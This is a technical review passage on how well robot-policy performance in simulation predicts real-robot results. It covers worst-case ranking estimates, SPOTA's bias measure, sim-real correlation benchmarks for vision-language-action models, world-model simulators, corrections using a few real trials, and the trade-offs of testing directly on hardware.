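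The checkpoints were also very similar, since they came from the flat part of the same training runs. If the true differences between them are no larger than the measurement errors on the robot, even a perfect simulator would reach a correlation of only about 0.7, because the ranking measured on the robot would be partly random. A simulator that fails to rank such similar checkpoints can still distinguish a controller that makes the robot walk from one that makes it fall.

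The worst-case estimate has a setting, $k$, that controls how pessimistic it is. The figure of 0.55 came from the best setting, $k = 2.5$, which Khor and Weng could identify only after they had the robot's results. A random order would reach 0.55 about 3 per cent of the time if $k$ were fixed in advance, and more often if the best of several settings were chosen afterwards. Khor and Weng acknowledge that the best $k$ is hard to determine and leave the choice to the user.

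Finally, the study compared rewards, not success rates. The training reward also included terms for the pelvis's position and speed, which the robot's sensors don't measure directly. The reward on the robot left these terms out, so part of the mismatch may come from comparing two different formulas. The results are a good reason not to pick a plateau checkpoint by its training reward, but they don't settle whether the success rate in simulation predicts the success rate on the robot.

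### Does a worst-case estimate rank policies better?

To calculate the worst case, Khor and Weng start from the share of time $q(s)$ that the simulated robot spends in each state $s$. They then look for different shares $\rho(s)$ that make the average reward as low as possible without straying too far from $q$:

$$\min_\rho \sum_s \psi(s)\,\rho(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s \rho(s) = 1, \quad \sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1 \le k$$

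Here $\psi(s)$ is the reward in state $s$. If $\mu$ is the average reward in simulation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the answer is $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{k}$, as long as $k$ is small enough that no share has to drop to zero. The method therefore favours policies with steady rewards. With $k = 1$, a policy that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4 scores 6, while one that averages 9.5 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 7.5. A robot with steadier rewards plausibly has more margin when the real world differs from the simulator.

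Khor and Weng also offer a proof that the worst-case ranking is always at least as likely to be right as the ordinary simulated one, whatever the value of $k$. Shifting weight towards bad states can increase the variance of the reward, but the first step of the proof assumes that it always reduces it. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the worst case shifts the success rate to 50 per cent, the variance rises to 0.25. The constraint allows this shift for any $k$ of about 1.8 or more, which includes the setting that gave the best result. In a later step, they also treat a lower upper limit on the error as if the error itself were lower.

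The theorem's conclusion also fails. Suppose that, both in simulation and on the robot, one policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Ordinary simulation ranks them correctly, but with $k = 2.5$ the method gives both a worst-case success rate of zero, so it can't distinguish them. For yes-or-no results, the method never improves a ranking. When $k$ is 2.5, it keeps the order of policies that succeed more than 71 per cent of the time and ties all those below that rate. Any benefit in the experiments must have come from how the reward varied from state to state, so a developer who ranks policies by success rate would gain nothing from the method.

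### Why training in a simulator overstates performance

We should generally expect a policy to do worse on the robot than in the simulator it was trained in, because its score in that simulator is too high. This is partly luck, just as the best of 20 equally good checkpoints looks better than it is. Training also favours behaviour that works only because the simulator's physics is wrong.

In 2018, Muratore, Treede and colleagues, in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, turned this problem into a stopping rule called SPOTA. Their training program varies physical properties such as masses, friction and delays. A policy trained on a limited number of these variations may suit them too well. They call the resulting loss the simulation optimisation bias:

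$$G(\theta_c) = \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\theta,\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\theta_c,\xi)]$$

where $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the expected return of a policy with weights $\theta$ under physics $\xi$, and $\theta_c$ is the candidate policy. The bias is the gap between the best possible average over all variations and the candidate's average.

Nobody knows the best possible policy, so SPOTA estimates the gap by comparing the candidate with a reference policy. To produce the reference, it draws a new set of physical variations and continues training from the candidate on that set. It then runs both policies on the new set, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and takes the difference between their returns. It repeats this with several new sets.

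Suppose the reference policy beats the candidate by 40 and 30 points on two variations and loses by 5 on a third. The program counts the loss as zero, because a reference that does worse than the candidate can't be the best policy, and gets an average gap of about 23. It then resamples the differences many times to find an upper confidence limit for the average. If this limit is below the developer's threshold, say 50 points, training ends. Otherwise the program trains a candidate on more variations and repeats the check.

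Unlike a plateau rule, SPOTA can continue training after the reward has levelled off. Its threshold is also easy to interpret, because it is the return that the policy might lose under new physics. But the check needs a lot of simulated data. With ten reference policies, each trained on as many variations as the candidate, it uses ten elevenths of the total.

The estimate can also be too low. Muratore and colleagues show that it does not understate the bias on average, provided each reference is the best possible policy for its variations. In practice, each reference is only a local optimum, and its training starts from the candidate. If the candidate is the policy that learned to stand still, the references may stand still too. The measured gap would then be close to zero, and training would end. The guarantee also covers only physics drawn from the same range as in training, so it does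 not cover effects that every variation leaves out.

The SPOTA experiments used a simulated arm that tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre. One SPOTA policy had an upper limit of about 55 points on its bias. That possible loss is not trivial in a task where a return above 350 was excellent and one below 200 was bad. The policy coped with large changes in several properties, but it failed when both kinds of friction were so high that the ball did not start rolling, and on very slippery plates with long delays. SPOTA held its performance over a wider range of conditions than a policy trained with fixed physics, although EPOpt, a more cautious rival method, did better than SPOTA at very low rolling friction.

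Muratore and colleagues also trained policies in one physics engine, Vortex, and ran them in another, Bullet. All the learned policies did worse in Bullet, but the performance of those trained on varied physics dropped less. This result supports training on varied physics. However, the researchers left tests on a real robot to future work, so the study provides no evidence that a low estimate of the bias predicts success on a real robot.

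### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

Kadian and colleagues asked this question about navigating robots in 2020 and proposed a coefficient for the correlation between simulated and real performance. In 2024, Li and colleagues took it up for robot arms with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real set-ups with matching camera views, appearance and control. As *Physical AI* explains, SIMPLER measures agreement in two ways. One is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates. The other is the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each mistake in the ranking by how much it matters:

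$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|R_i - R_j|\;w_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if simulation puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If the metric is zero, simulation put no pair in the wrong order.

SIMPLER's rankings agreed well with results on the real robots in the original study. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) later found only weak agreement in a test that, according to Hickok, covered five policies, three simulators and 1,115 real attempts. *Physical AI* sensibly concludes that a developer has to check the agreement again whenever the policies or the conditions change.

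Most newer studies also concern arms that learned from human demonstrations and not by reinforcement learning. Many test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Hickok's five policies consist of four such models and an agent in which a language model plans and places objects but leaves grasping to one of the four:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
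|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. This is good evidence that the simulator separates strong policies from weak ones. The evidence is weaker for the lower half of the table, because the last three policies succeeded 11, 8 and 7 times in 45 real attempts and could easily change places in a new test. The success rates in simulation are poor predictors of the success rates on the robot. GR00T would have passed a 50 per cent threshold in simulation, but it failed three times out of four on the robot.

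Perfect agreement between simulated and real rankings is weaker evidence when a study compares fewer policies. *DREAM* (2026) reports Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 for two tasks in a reconstructed scene, with no ranking mistakes, but it compared only three policies. A random ordering of three policies would match the real ranking one time in six. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across four types of policy, three tasks and several levels of difficulty.

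A larger comparison, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), had less encouraging results. It covered nine models tested both in a simulated benchmark, RoboDojo, and on real robots. The rank correlation between simulated and real performance was between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the measure. With nine models, even 0.58 could be chance. The models did much worse on the robots than in simulation at tasks that need precise alignment, such as hanging up mugs and inserting tubes. The drop was smaller for stacking bowls and sweeping blocks.

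Faults in a simulator can also distort a ranking. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) repaired errors in how another benchmark, RoboTwin, simulates contact between objects. For five models, the rank correlation between results in simulation and on a real robot rose from 0.40 to 0.97. But the four best models succeeded between 20 and 24 times in 30 real attempts, so their true order is uncertain. RoboTwin's mean maximum rank violation before the repair works out to only 0.08, because the models it had put in the wrong order were almost equally good. The study retrained the models for the robot and tested them on different tasks, so it compared types of model rather than the same policies.

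*Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compared two policies on five tasks, but the real trials showed with confidence which policy was better on only two. The simulations matched the real result on one of these tasks but not the other, so the study does not report a ranking score. Other studies should also check whether their real trials rank the policies reliably, because otherwise they can't show that a simulator ranks them correctly.

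Simulated success rates can be too high or too low. In Hickok's study, they were 9 to 31 percentage points too high, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the arm touched it. In *DREAM*, they were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. In *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), the largest gaps were about 10 points, as in a fruit-sorting task with a score of 0.90 in simulation and 1.00 on the robot. Hickok recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones, but this is safe only for the simulator in Hickok's study and similar policies.

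A good correlation may also weaken once developers start optimising for the simulated score. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even small differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a robot by raising its score in simulation. This is the same bias that SPOTA estimates, except that the developer does the optimising. *Contact-Anchored Policies* generates many different scenes for each task, which makes it harder to fit the policy to the peculiarities of one scene.

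### Simulators learned from video

Some researchers replace the physics engine with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. They then don't have to build every object and measure its friction. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies inside such a model and had a language model, GPT-4o, score the resulting videos. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a leaderboard of real trials, and the whole test took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The agreement improved as the number of trials grew.

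The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini Robotics policies in a model based on the video generator Veo. For the strongest policy, simulated and real performance had a correlation of 0.86 across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, but success rates were lower in the model than on the robot. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) is more relevant to choosing a checkpoint because it tested intermediate checkpoints as well as final ones. It tested four types of policy on four tasks and found strong correlations between simulated and real scores, although scores were slightly higher in simulation.

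World models can predict success when the real attempt fails, which is particularly bad for a safety check. Hickok cites research in which published models often did this. A physics engine may get friction wrong but still calculates whether the gripper holds the object, whereas a world model trained mostly on successful attempts may just show the object in the gripper. High correlations across policies do not rule this out, because a model that overestimates every policy's success rate can still rank the policies correctly.

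### Adding a few real trials

A developer who needs a success rate and not just a ranking can use a small number of real trials to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy on $n$ situations both on the robot and in simulation, and on $N$ further situations in simulation only. One version of their estimate is

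$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

where $f$ is a simulated score and $Y$ a real one. Suppose that a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated attempts. In 50 other situations, it succeeds 84 per cent of the time in simulation and 66 per cent on the robot. The correction is −18 points, so the estimated real success rate is 62 per cent.

The estimate is right on average however wrong the simulator is, but it is only more precise than the real trials alone if the two scores move together. If they have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, the differences have variance

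$$\text{Var}(Y - f) = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $r$ is above 0.5. More simulated trials reduce the uncertainty, but only down to a limit set by these differences and the number of real trials.

Badithela and colleagues compared simulated and real trials of a Franka arm, using about 120 real objects and up to 2,100 more in simulation, with 60 paired trials at a time. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the confidence interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over a quarter. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth. When they tested the second policy only from its three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and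 simulation didn't reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

These savings are modest given the work of building the simulation. The last result is also a reason for caution about the high correlations between whole policies, because a simulator may rank eight policies well and still be useless for predicting which objects a single policy will drop.

### The case for going to the robot first

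Some policies fail in simulation but work on the robot. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained only on real data placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.74 across all tasks and 0.96 for general manipulation alone. *X2Real* concludes that its simulator is adequate for evaluating real robots. That may be true of averages, but a developer who relied on the simulator for the glasses task would have rejected a policy that succeeded in most real attempts.

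*SimFoundry* (2026) reports similar cases. In a dish-stacking task, three policies had success rates of 100, 100 and 40 per cent on the robot and 34, 64 and 0 per cent in simulation. The Pearson correlation is 0.88, and by the study's measure the simulation ranked the policies without error. Yet a pass mark of 70 per cent in simulation would have rejected all three, including the two that never failed on the robot, so the filter argument's assumption that ready policies nearly always pass does not hold here.

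Hardware tests can also be cheap and quick. The parts for the arm in Hickok's study cost about 120 to 150 US dollars, and a typical attempt by Galaxea 0.5 took 38 seconds. At that pace, 45 attempts take about half an hour, plus the time to reset the objects. To build the simulation, Hickok had to reconstruct about 60 physical objects and adjust each one to match the original. For a light arm that can't hurt anyone, testing the policy on the robot is often quicker and better than testing it in simulation.

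The robot can also learn from real-world data what it can't learn in simulation. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, had a Franka arm push a puck. A policy trained for the task in simulation failed in all six real trials. They then used the simulator to train policies that explored by moving the puck in many different ways, and had the real robot learn the task from the resulting data. This worked in all six trials. They explain that exploring needs less precision than finishing the task, so it can still work when simulator errors make the finished policy fail. They also prove, for a simplified class of problems, that this approach can be exponentially more efficient than transferring the finished policy directly or learning without a simulator.

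A strict simulated test would reject such exploring policies, even though the robot needs them. But the robot still had to practise, which is much more dangerous for a humanoid than for an arm with a puck. The failed direct transfer also shows that simulated training alone was not enough, which is another reason for caution before any hardware run.

Realistic simulation can also hinder training. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, extend Morgenstein's warning about stiff joint controllers and poor exploration to large humanoids, which need the stiffness to hold themselves up. By their calculation, the stiffness a robot needs grows with the fourth power of its size, but the available torque grows only with the third. They first trained the Apollo humanoid in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. They then trained a second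 policy to reproduce the motion in a MuJoCo model checked against the real robot, and ran that policy on the robot. They give no success rates, so the benefit is hard to judge. Their method supports using a less realistic simulator early in training, but the final policy still came from the accurate one, so it gives no reason to skip a realistic test at the end.

Whether to keep a policy off the robot because it failed in simulation depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the invented example, out of 100 candidates, the simulated test keeps 30 unready policies off the robot and wrongly rejects two or three ready ones. It prevents about 12 bad runs for each good policy lost, which is well worth it if a bad run can break a humanoid's leg. If ready policies pass only 60 per cent of the time, the test still prevents 30 bad runs but loses 20 good policies. In that case, the developer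 of a small arm should probably try the rejected policies on the hardware anyway. The developer of a humanoid could do the same with the robot hanging from a gantry, and use the results to find out what the simulator gets wrong.
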